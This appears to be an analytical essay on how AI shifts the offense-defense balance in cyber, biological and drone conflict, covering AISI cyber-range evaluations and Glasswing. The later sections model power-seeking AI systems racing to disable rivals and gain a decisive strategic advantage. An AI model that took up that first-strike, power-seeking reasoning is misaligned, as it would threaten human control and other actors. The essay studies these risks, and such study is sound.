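Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offense-defense balance can depend on how much both sides spend, as well as on the ratio between them. Definitions of the balance often assume that only the ratio matters, so that if 3 million dollars of attack just overcomes 1 million of defence, 6 million should just overcome 2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, since the attacker goes around it, while a wall along the whole border may be very hard to pass. Doubling the spending on the wall can therefore give the defender far more than twice the protection.

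In their model of a ground invasion, the defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its army evenly along the front. The attacker masses its army at a few points. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point, and the attacker needs a local advantage to break through because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover.

Suppose there are ten points to attack, with room for one unit of troops at each, and the attacker needs a 2 to 1 advantage to win at a point. If each side has one unit and the defender spreads its troops evenly, the attacker can send its whole unit to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. It loses two tenths of a unit overcoming that defense, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, only 0.8 do, and with five, none do, because the defender now has half a unit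 at every point and the attacker cannot fit more than one. The advantage passes from the attacker to the defender as both armies grow, even though they remain equal in size.

The Normandy landings of 1944 fit this pattern. The Allies ran a long deception campaign so that Germany would spread its forces over many possible landing sites, and they still came close to the limit of what they could land at once, with congestion on Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had far larger forces, Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily. Biddle, a leading sceptic about technology's influence on the offense-defense balance, also found support for this effect of scale. In a model with several dozen parameters that he and his colleagues built in 1991, adding forces to both sides above a certain density of troops reduced the attacker's ability to take ground.

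### Ten flaws

Software security works in much the same way, on Garfinkel and Dafoe's account. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four of them in Windows. If a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one at random, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

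expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Here A and D are the attacker's and defender's efforts, neither larger than N. With ten flaws, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 at five units each, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten.

An attacker often needs only one way in, so the chance of having at least one zero-day may be more relevant than the average number. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1−p), so the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is:

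1 − (1 − p(1−p))^10

This rises from 61 percent at p = 0.1 to 94 percent at p = 0.5, then falls to 61 percent at p = 0.9 and 9 percent at p = 0.99. Two weak sides tend to find different flaws, whereas two extremely good sides both find almost all of them.

AI that searches for software flaws raises p, the chance of finding a given flaw, for both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to have a clear advantage if they can eventually find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. The transition could be dangerous, because raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 helps attackers, and even at 0.9 they are no worse off than at 0.1.

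The result depends heavily on the attacker's and defender's searches being independent. Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which would help the defender. If the two searches gave identical results for 80 percent of flaws and were independent for the rest, the attacker's chance at p = 0.5 would fall from 94 percent to about 40 percent. Open weights could increase this overlap, since an attacker and a defender who run the same downloaded model will probably notice many of the same flaws. A defender who runs the model first and fixes what it finds removes much of what others could find with it. But this does not protect the defender from a rival with a better model that nobody else can download.

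### Many attackers, many defenders

Wide access to AI changes the number of people searching for flaws as well as their skill. The table gives the chance that at least one attacker finds any of the ten flaws that every defender missed. It assumes that all searches are independent and that defenders share every fix at once.

| Chance of finding each flaw | One attacker, one defender | Ten attackers, one defender | One attacker, ten defenders | Ten of each |
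|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | over 99.9% | 30% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 65% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Extra attackers matter most when each is weak, because each finds flaws the others missed. If one attacker has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw, it already finds nearly everything, so nine more add almost nothing. Ten defenders who pool their discoveries do much better than one, even if each is only modestly skilled. If each has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, all ten will miss it only about once in a thousand times.

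Ten weak searchers on each side are equivalent to one much better searcher on each side. Wide access therefore moves both sides along the same curve as better tools do, and the defender gains the advantage at a lower level of individual skill. On the left of the curve, where individual skill is low, wide access helps the attacker. At p = 0.1, going from one searcher to ten on each side raises the chance of a successful attack from 61 to 92 percent.

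The outcome depends heavily on whether defenders share fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in fixing flaws as a single defender, which is roughly right for a popular operating system with automatic updates. It is wrong for ten hospitals that each run their own old software. If each hospital has ten flaws of its own, one defender and one attacker, and p (each side's chance of finding a given flaw) is 0.9, the attackers are almost certain to get into at least one hospital. Finding a flaw also protects no one until someone installs the fix, and an attacker can read a published fix to learn what was broken.

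### When more defence never catches up

More investment does not always end up favouring the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together sufficient for growing investment to favour the attacker first and the defender later. At low investment, the attacker must be able to find gaps. At high investment, the defender must be able to cover every route of attack as fully as possible, and full coverage of a route must stop attacks along it. The attack as a whole must also fail if it fails on every route.

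Missiles probably do not meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time. If every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles score one hit on average and a thousand score a hundred, although the ship has fired a hundred times as many interceptors. To do better, the defender would have to fill the air around the ship so densely that no missile could pass, but interceptors packed that tightly would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from sure, but they think defensive drones might manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn.

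Their paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work. A defender probably could not block every route of attack, because a pathogen can enter through anyone who breathes, although vaccines, air filters and early detection would all reduce the number of routes. A defence that lets through one attack in a hundred may be excellent against burglars, but useless when a single attack could kill most of humanity.

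### Seizing and destroying

Someone who breaks into a rival's data centre might wreck the chips or take them over to run models. Hirshleifer's formula describes only seizure, which changes how a fixed total is divided between the contestants. Wrecking the chips makes the rival poorer without directly making the attacker richer.

A weapon can be excellent for destroying a place but poor for conquering it. Nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so nuclear weapons overwhelmingly favour the attacker when the aim is to destroy cities. But they are almost useless for taking over a working city, and a country that has them is very hard to conquer. Calling them "offense-dominant" without specifying the purpose can therefore cause confusion.

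If conflicts are decisive, the power to seize resources favours a single winner, because each victory strengthens the victor for the next conflict. The power to destroy can deter the leader from attacking. Suppose A holds 60 percent of the world's resources and could certainly seize B's 40 percent, but B could destroy 30 percent of what A started with, even after losing. A would gain 40 points and lose 18, so a ruthless A would attack. If A started with 80 percent, it would gain 20 and lose 24. As A's share grows, it has less to take and more to lose, and in this example attacking becomes a net loss once A holds more than about 77 percent.

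An experiment by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues gives some support to this. People played a game in which they divided their effort between producing and taking from others. When losers could destroy resources after their defeat, players could put less effort into taking, and the group could do better overall. When the same people met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting a lot at first. However, the players risked only money, and they could not disarm each other before the game began.

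Disarming a rival matters because a weaker actor's ability to destroy protects it only if that ability survives an attack. If A has 60 units and B has 40, and A destroys 30 of B's without retaliation, A's share of the remaining units rises from 60 to 86 percent, even though A has seized nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who ask how many superintelligent AI systems would end up sharing power, define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers any rival without a defence in place. From this definition, and from evidence that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity at low levels of investment, they assign a fairly high probability to a single winner. That conclusion is much harder to reach if the victim of a cyberattack still has its missiles.

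*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an essay that prompted an online exchange, argues that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap and that mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of armed parties grows. Defence against all of these weapons is hopeless, it argues, because an attacker can always pick the least protected target, or start two pandemics at once to overwhelm defences that could handle one. The essay concludes that a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments together, would have to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else. It suggests that even a few altruists among the rulers might be enough to protect ordinary people, by threatening to retaliate against colleagues who wanted to get rid of them, much as North Korea's bomb protects it from the United States.

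One commenter on the essay replies that North Korea's bomb protects the regime, while the country's citizens have nothing similar to use against their own government. The commenter doubts that any weapon would let a small cell defeat an army, but thinks it desirable that a few people can *harm* the strongest. The commenter argues that rulers had to start taking peasants seriously once guns let a peasant kill a knight, and that democracy followed. This history is too simple, since many heavily armed societies have been tyrannies, but it partly resembles Orwell's view of the musket.

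A weapon is more useful for bargaining if its holder can aim it. A peasant with a musket can threaten one knight without endangering anyone else, and can put the gun down if the knight complies. An engineered disease spreads to people outside the conflict and possibly to the person who released it. It is therefore a poor bargaining tool for anyone with something to lose, and most useful to people who want general destruction or do not care whether they cause it. Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, and when a thousand people hold such a weapon, a threat of retaliation may not stop the people most likely to use it.

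Open weights probably add more to a small group's power to destroy than to its power to seize. Taking and holding territory, markets or data centres requires far more people, machines and money than a free download provides. Destruction can require much less, depending on the weapon. If so, wide access could give small groups some protection against a conqueror but do little to make them its equal. The harm this protection might bring to others would depend on how many of the available weapons can be aimed at a chosen target.

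## The offense-defense balance in cyber, biological and conventional conflict

Researchers know most about AI's effect on cyber conflict, because they can build a mock company network and let a model attack it. They cannot run a comparable test for a pandemic or a ground war. The best evidence for biology is one laboratory trial, and for conventional war it is a few recent conflicts in which many other things also changed.

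### Attacking a practice network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better a month later and also solved Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment.

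Both were easy targets because nobody defended them and setting off alarms had no consequences for the model. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company with valuable commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate parts for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated machine for administrators, and automatic protection software. The model had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines, and AISI had not planted a route for it to find.

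| Range | Results published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
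| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The counts exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated fault cut short. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

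Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real network of the same quality. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows protection that clashed with the simulation. The machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without breaking in from outside. Most importantly, no person or AI was watching for intruders. A security team that noticed something odd in the first hour of a fifteen-hour attack would have plenty of time to remove the intruder.

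But the test may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or human guidance would probably improve them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, says many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). It thinks the newest models may already be able to break into some British companies without human help.

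OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found that the model could endanger real systems but had no success against fully hardened targets. "Hardened" may mean different things in different tests, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

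A cyber range without defenders tests only offense. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI agents that monitor the network, strengthen it and respond during the attack, and notes that attacker and defender then benefit from the same progress in AI. Their relative strength can still change. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of a program with ten flaws, better searching by both sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

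### Old flaws and cheap models

Real attacks have mostly been less inventive than the attack on Zero Energy. The NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks on British organisations from September 2026. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attackers ran security-testing software with cheap open models or with models accessed through illegal resellers. None of the flaws they exploited was new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and some knocked services offline or broke into systems.

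This is fairly direct evidence that open weights help attackers today, but some attackers would still have had access to models through resellers if nobody had published any weights.

In the ten-flaws example, the outcome depended on who found a flaw first. Here the flaws were already public, and the victims had not fixed them. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites a similar finding from the NCSC's annual report, that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

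### Finding flaws is cheap, and checking them is slow

Defenders can use the same models on their own systems, where they have the source code and permission to try anything. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a test copy of the institute's research platform. The models found several real flaws, which engineers then fixed. One flaw let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps, and a routine review would probably have missed it. A model found it for less than £150, and the whole exercise used less than £1,000 of model time.

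The engineers' time was the larger cost. The simplest method, asking a model to read the code and list its weaknesses, produced the most alarming reports, many of them exaggerated or wrong. AISI needed its most experienced engineers to work out which were accurate.

Project Glasswing has met the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor VulnCheck. Most of the rest had not reached the public register, which listed 7,349 findings, or 5,276 after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports.

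Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* attributes part of the delay to human review of the reports. In October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he received. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

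These numbers cover only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products quietly, so those fixes never appear in the register. The project may therefore have done far more good than the 217 fixes suggest, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

### Why installing a fix matters more than writing it

While a developer is writing a fix, the flaw is usually still secret, and only attackers who have found it themselves can use it. Once the fix is out, anyone can study what changed to find the flaw. The number of possible attackers therefore jumps when almost nobody has installed the fix.

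Suppose attackers need w days after publication to prepare an attack, and organisations take T days on average to install the fix. If every organisation that has not yet installed it is equally likely to do so on any given day, the share still exposed when attacks begin is:

exposed share = e^(−w/T)

| Average time to install | Attack ready after 7 days | After 1 day | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
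| 40 days | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 7 days | 37% | 87% | 99% |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 37% | 96% |
| 2 hours | almost 0% | almost 0% | 61% |

The formula does not include the time it took to write the fix, so AI that writes fixes in minutes would not change any number in the table.

The top row is close to current practice at large companies. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates, in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to fix a critical flaw. He sells a remedy, so he may favour a high figure. But if he is roughly right, most of these companies are exposed whether attackers need a week or an hour to exploit a flaw. Faster attacks hurt organisations that update within a day or a week, which used to be quick enough. The NCSC now advises fixing flaws within hours.

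The model leaves out flaws that attackers find first. Hellekson says that, by some measures, exploitation now begins a week before defenders know a flaw exists. In such cases, defenders gain from finding flaws sooner and writing fixes faster.

Installing security updates is slow for reasons that better models only partly address. An update can break other software, so companies test it first. Hospitals cannot restart their equipment whenever they like. Some machines in power stations and factories cannot run modern security software. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them.

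### Early access for defenders

One proposal is to give defenders the best models before attackers have anything similar. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues for fixing the most important flaws that frontier models reveal, then using AI to monitor continuously for new attacks. AISI found that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so defenders with first access would have roughly that long before anyone could download an equivalent.

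Five months is a useful head start. If organisations take 40 days on average to install a fix, only about 2 percent would still be exposed 150 days after its release. Early access also doesn't have to reach every defender to be useful. Glasswing began with about 40 organisations, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), but they included Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, whose fixes can protect people outside the project.

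The formula assumes that every defender eventually updates, but many never do. If a fifth of organisations never install a fix, the exposed share can't fall below 20 percent, however long the head start. Publishing the fix may even leave those organisations worse off, because more attackers then know about the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, warned when Glasswing began that attackers would gain disproportionately while defenders struggled with the large number of updates. In 2025 the NCSC had already predicted a divide between organisations that can keep pace and those that can't (City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*).

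Both sides are probably right about different defenders. Early access should help a lot with phones, browsers and cloud services, which update automatically, but much less with old hospital systems and industrial equipment, which are attractive targets for anyone who wants to do serious damage. The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

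Early access also concentrates power, because during the head start only one developer and the partners it chooses have the model, which can be used for attack as well as defence. A government outside that group might worry about this. Defenders without special access also need a model that will help them when they are under attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### Who gains from a cyberattack

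In Hirshleifer's terms, most cyberattacks are not very decisive. An intruder who gains administrative control of a network usually keeps it only until the owner notices. The owner still has the building, the staff and perhaps a clean backup, and can disconnect the machines and rebuild. Ransomware gangs know this, which is why they demand money instead of trying to run the company.

A victim cannot undo the theft of knowledge. The fictional company in Zero Energy could recover its computers but not the secrecy of its research, and a rival that stole a frontier model would keep it.

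Wide access to AI gives tools to far more defenders than attackers, since almost every organisation has something to defend. But an attacker benefits as soon as the model runs, while a defender benefits only after someone has checked the results and installed the fixes. Wide access could well be a net gain for organisations with automatic updates or a supplier that handles their security, but it has probably left others less secure so far.

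### What the biology trial found

Frontier models do very well on written biology tests, and many researchers worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help novices in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and frontier models with their safety filters off, and the other half could use only the internet.

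Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

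So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. A modest improvement is therefore plausible for these models and participants, but a tenfold one looks very unlikely.

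The models date from mid-2025 and are now more than a year old. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. We can infer little from it about how much AI would help a trained biologist.

The British government drew a more worrying conclusion from AISI's tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is hard to compare with the trial. Both findings could be true if models help people with single procedures but few people complete a whole sequence. In the trial,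 the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

Open weights add a further problem because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Developers of biological models can remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it.

### Why biological defence is slow

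A pathogen that spreads from person to person keeps infecting people after its release with little further effort by the attacker. If cases double every five days and nothing slows the spread, they grow about a million-fold in a hundred days. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen, develop a countermeasure and get it to a large share of the population.

Detecting an outbreak, testing a vaccine and manufacturing it all take time that AI can shorten only partly. People may infect others before they feel ill, so an outbreak can be large by the time a hospital notices anything unusual. A vaccine has to go through trials in people, whose bodies respond no faster to a vaccine designed by a computer. In 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but Western countries did not authorise any Covid vaccine until about eleven months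 later. Factories then had to make billions of doses.

Institutions add their own delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could speed up technology far more than it speeds up the people and procedures that have to respond. It gives the example of American regulators, who met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. A rule requiring fifteen days' public notice may have contributed to the delay.

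Masks and air filters work even against germs that nobody has identified. But people have to own them before the attack, and in 2020 hospitals in rich countries ran out of masks. Large stockpiles and cleaner air in buildings would shift the balance considerably towards defenders. They depend much more on money and political will than on access to AI.

An attacker can use a pathogen to kill or threaten, but not to hold territory or run a government. A state might try to get around this by secretly vaccinating its own people first, but vaccinating millions of people is hard to hide, and the pathogen could mutate until the vaccine no longer worked. Biological weapons are therefore much more likely to ruin a world of many powers than to produce a single winner.

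Wide access also helps defenders less in biology than in software. Giving more people a model that can design vaccines does not add factories to make them. A public health laboratory in a poor country could use an open model to interpret its samples without depending on a foreign company, which would be a real benefit. But on balance, wide access to highly capable biological AI probably favours attackers, although there is still only weak evidence that current models help novices much.

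### Drones and taking ground

A small drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a tank worth millions. In Ukraine, such drones have mostly helped defenders by making ground harder to take. An invader needs to gather troops and vehicles at one point to break through, but drones now watch the front almost constantly and can strike such a gathering within minutes. Russia gained roughly 4,000 square kilometres in 2024 and somewhat more in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine each year, with enormous loss of life.

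Minefields, artillery and shortages of trained troops slowed both armies, as did drones. Biddle's point that tactics matter more than weapons applies here too, because drones have helped armies to advance elsewhere. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones, against which Armenia had few good defences, to destroy Armenian armour and air defences. It won back much of Nagorno-Karabakh and the land around it in 44 days. In early 2025 Russian drones attacked the main road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, which helped Russia to drive them out.

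Cheap drones may favour whichever side can see and strike the other's supplies, which is often but not always the defender. When both sides have many drones, the front tends to move slowly. This makes decisive conquest less likely, which helps several powers survive but can also make wars very long.

Drones can destroy targets far beyond the front without taking any ground. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers parked on several air bases. Estimates of the damage differ widely, but the attack showed how effective a surprise first strike can be against expensive targets in the open.

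Small AI models can increasingly steer a drone through the last part of its flight after jamming has cut off its pilot. These models need little computing power, so publishing them would put the technique within reach of almost any armed group. The war in Myanmar suggests that easy access to drone technology might help the weaker side only until the stronger side buys it in bulk. Rebels there used cheap drones from late 2023 to help capture many army posts, but the army then acquired large numbers of its own and retook several towns in 2025.

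## When a short lead is enough to disable rivals

Myanmar's army had more than a year to respond to the rebels' drones, and it survived long enough to buy its own. An actor that falls behind in AI may not get that long. The leader might be able to disable every rival during the lag, which is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and a follower reaching it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a race in their Lag-Attack-Defense model. The competitors are AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same calculation applies to a state or company that uses AI against its rivals.

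### A race between attack and defence

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In this model it ends earlier, once a system is free to act and able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The simplest version has two systems. The first knows that it is first and attacks as soon as it can. The second expects an attack and starts to build a defence as soon as its own takeoff ends. Four lengths of time matter:

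- T, the length of takeoff, which is the same for both
- L, the lag between the start of the first takeoff and the start of the second
- A, the time it takes to plan and carry out an attack
- D, the time it takes to plan and carry out a defence

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can attack after T + A, and the follower has its defence ready after L + T + D. The leader wins if:

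T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides, so it cancels:

A < L + D

Suppose the lag is four months. If takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes in month 2 and the follower in month 6. If it lasts three years, they finish in months 36 and 40. The follower is four months late either way. The gap changes if their takeoffs differ in length. If the leader needs six months and the follower needs ten, perhaps because it has fewer chips or spends longer making its system safe, the follower finishes eight months after the leader.

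In the model, offence has the advantage because the follower has to make up the lag before it can start on a defence. If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins with any lag. With a four-month lag and one month to defend, more than one power survives only if a disabling attack takes more than five months. Even if the follower could defend itself instantly, the attack would have to take more than four months.

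A follower can do much better by starting its defence early. If ordinary engineers with weaker AI begin three months before takeoff ends, the follower survives if the attack takes more than two months. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour giving defenders this kind of head start, especially through automatic tools that find and fix flaws.

### Putting numbers in

Nobody knows how long any of these steps would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. Their first method needs only a judgement about how the lengths of the lag, attack and defence rank. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. In their example, someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days, and defences that take about half as long as attacks might put 92 percent on those cases. The true chance of a single winner could be higher, because the lag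 and defence can together outlast the attack even when neither does alone, as with a lag of four months, a defence of two and an attack of five.

Their second method models each time as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average and a spread. The table shows their two cases, and we can read the times as days.

| Average lag | Average attack | Average defence | Chance of a single winner |
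|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

These results look more certain than they should because the assumed spreads are very narrow. In the second case the standard deviation is 3 days for the lag and the attack and 1 day for the defence, so the attack almost never takes less than three weeks. If we keep the same averages but widen the standard deviations to 10 days for the lag, 15 for the attack and 2 for the defence, the chance of a single winner rises to about 25 percent. This figure is rough because such wide curves allow a few impossible negative times. Most people should be less sure of these times than the table assumes, which would give them a less extreme answer than either row.

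Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the lag probably shrinks as more developers enter the race and grows if progress comes in unpredictable jumps. Suppose, for example, that each developer reaches some capability at a random point within two years. With five developers, the second reaches it four months after the first on average. With eleven, the average gap is two months. But the last of the five reaches it about sixteen months after the first. A crowded field may therefore protect the second developer while leaving the slowest exposed.

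### Would the leader attack?

The simple model assumes that the leader attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax this by letting each side weigh the possible outcomes. If V is how much the leader values victory, N how much it values not attacking, and F how much it values a failed attack, it attacks when its chance of success is greater than:

(N − F) / (V − F)

Suppose the leader values a successful attack at 100 (V), holding back at 60 (N) and a failed attack at 50 (F). It then attacks if its chance of success is more than 20 percent. If failure would bring a ruinous response, so that F is −200, the chance must be more than about 87 percent. If failure is no worse than holding back, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in most cases unless failure carries a heavy penalty, partly because a rival left alone might later overtake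 the leader and attack it. They also expect followers to defend themselves even when they will probably fail, since the alternative may be permanent defeat.

The leader could also defend itself first. A follower's attack then succeeds only if A + L < D, because the follower has to make up its lag. If the lag is one month, the attack takes one month and the defence takes four, the attack would still succeed. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that many leaders would choose to defend. They argue that a failed attack leaves the leader in roughly the same position as a successful defence, facing an undefeated, hostile rival. That argument is hard to accept when the rival has nuclear weapons and knows who attacked it.

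Uncertainty about who is ahead makes defence more attractive. Suppose a leader's attack beats a follower's defence 60 percent of the time, and a leader that defends is safe. A holder that knows it leads gets a 60 percent chance of victory by attacking, and the worst that can happen is a stalemate. Now suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be the follower, and expects its rival to attack. The odds change a great deal:

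| Choice | Victory | Survival without victory | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Defend | 0% | 70% | 30% |

A holder that knows it is ahead will attack if it prefers victory to survival at all, but one that is uncertain will attack only if it values victory more than about 1.7 times as much as survival (counting defeat as zero). This higher threshold requires that defence have some chance of being ready in time. If everybody knew that a leader's attack always succeeded, a holder that feared it was behind would gain nothing by defending.

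Having many rivals also favours defence. In the model, one completed defence works against attacks from everyone, but an attacker that wants to rule alone has to divide its effort among all its rivals and disable every one. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of disabling each rival, its chance of disabling all of them is 59 percent with five rivals and 35 percent with ten. More rivals also mean more possible attackers, which gives each holder another reason to spend on defence.

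The assumption of independence matters because one attack may work on all ten rivals if they run the same software with the same flaw. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expects open development to make AI systems more alike, because different labs can build on the same code. Rivals added by open release could therefore provide less protection than the same number of independent ones.

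The model also leaves out bargaining. Two sides that expect a costly fight could make a deal instead, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the follower would have little reason to trust one. After taking the follower's concessions, the leader would still gain by attacking, possibly from a stronger position. Their advice to keep rivals unsure of one another's strength depends on this assumption. If the two sides could make and keep a deal, knowing each other's strength might help them avoid war.

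### Six months, or thirty years

In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, Bostrom imagines two AI projects six months apart and concludes that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Each project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which most of the system's improvement comes from the system itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover point.

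In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of takeoff makes no difference, because an attack succeeds if it finishes before the defence does and fails otherwise. Bostrom's view seems more realistic if a wider capability gap makes attacks quicker. The speed of takeoff then matters, because it determines how large a capability gap a six-month lead creates and therefore how long an attack takes.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a short lead could be enough even without a sudden leap. He starts from Christiano's expectation that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships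 arrived. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster.

The historical claim is plausible for single weapons but less so for whole countries. Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 would very likely have won a war against the entire world of 1910. But its aircraft and tanks would soon have needed fuel and spare parts that nobody made in 1910.

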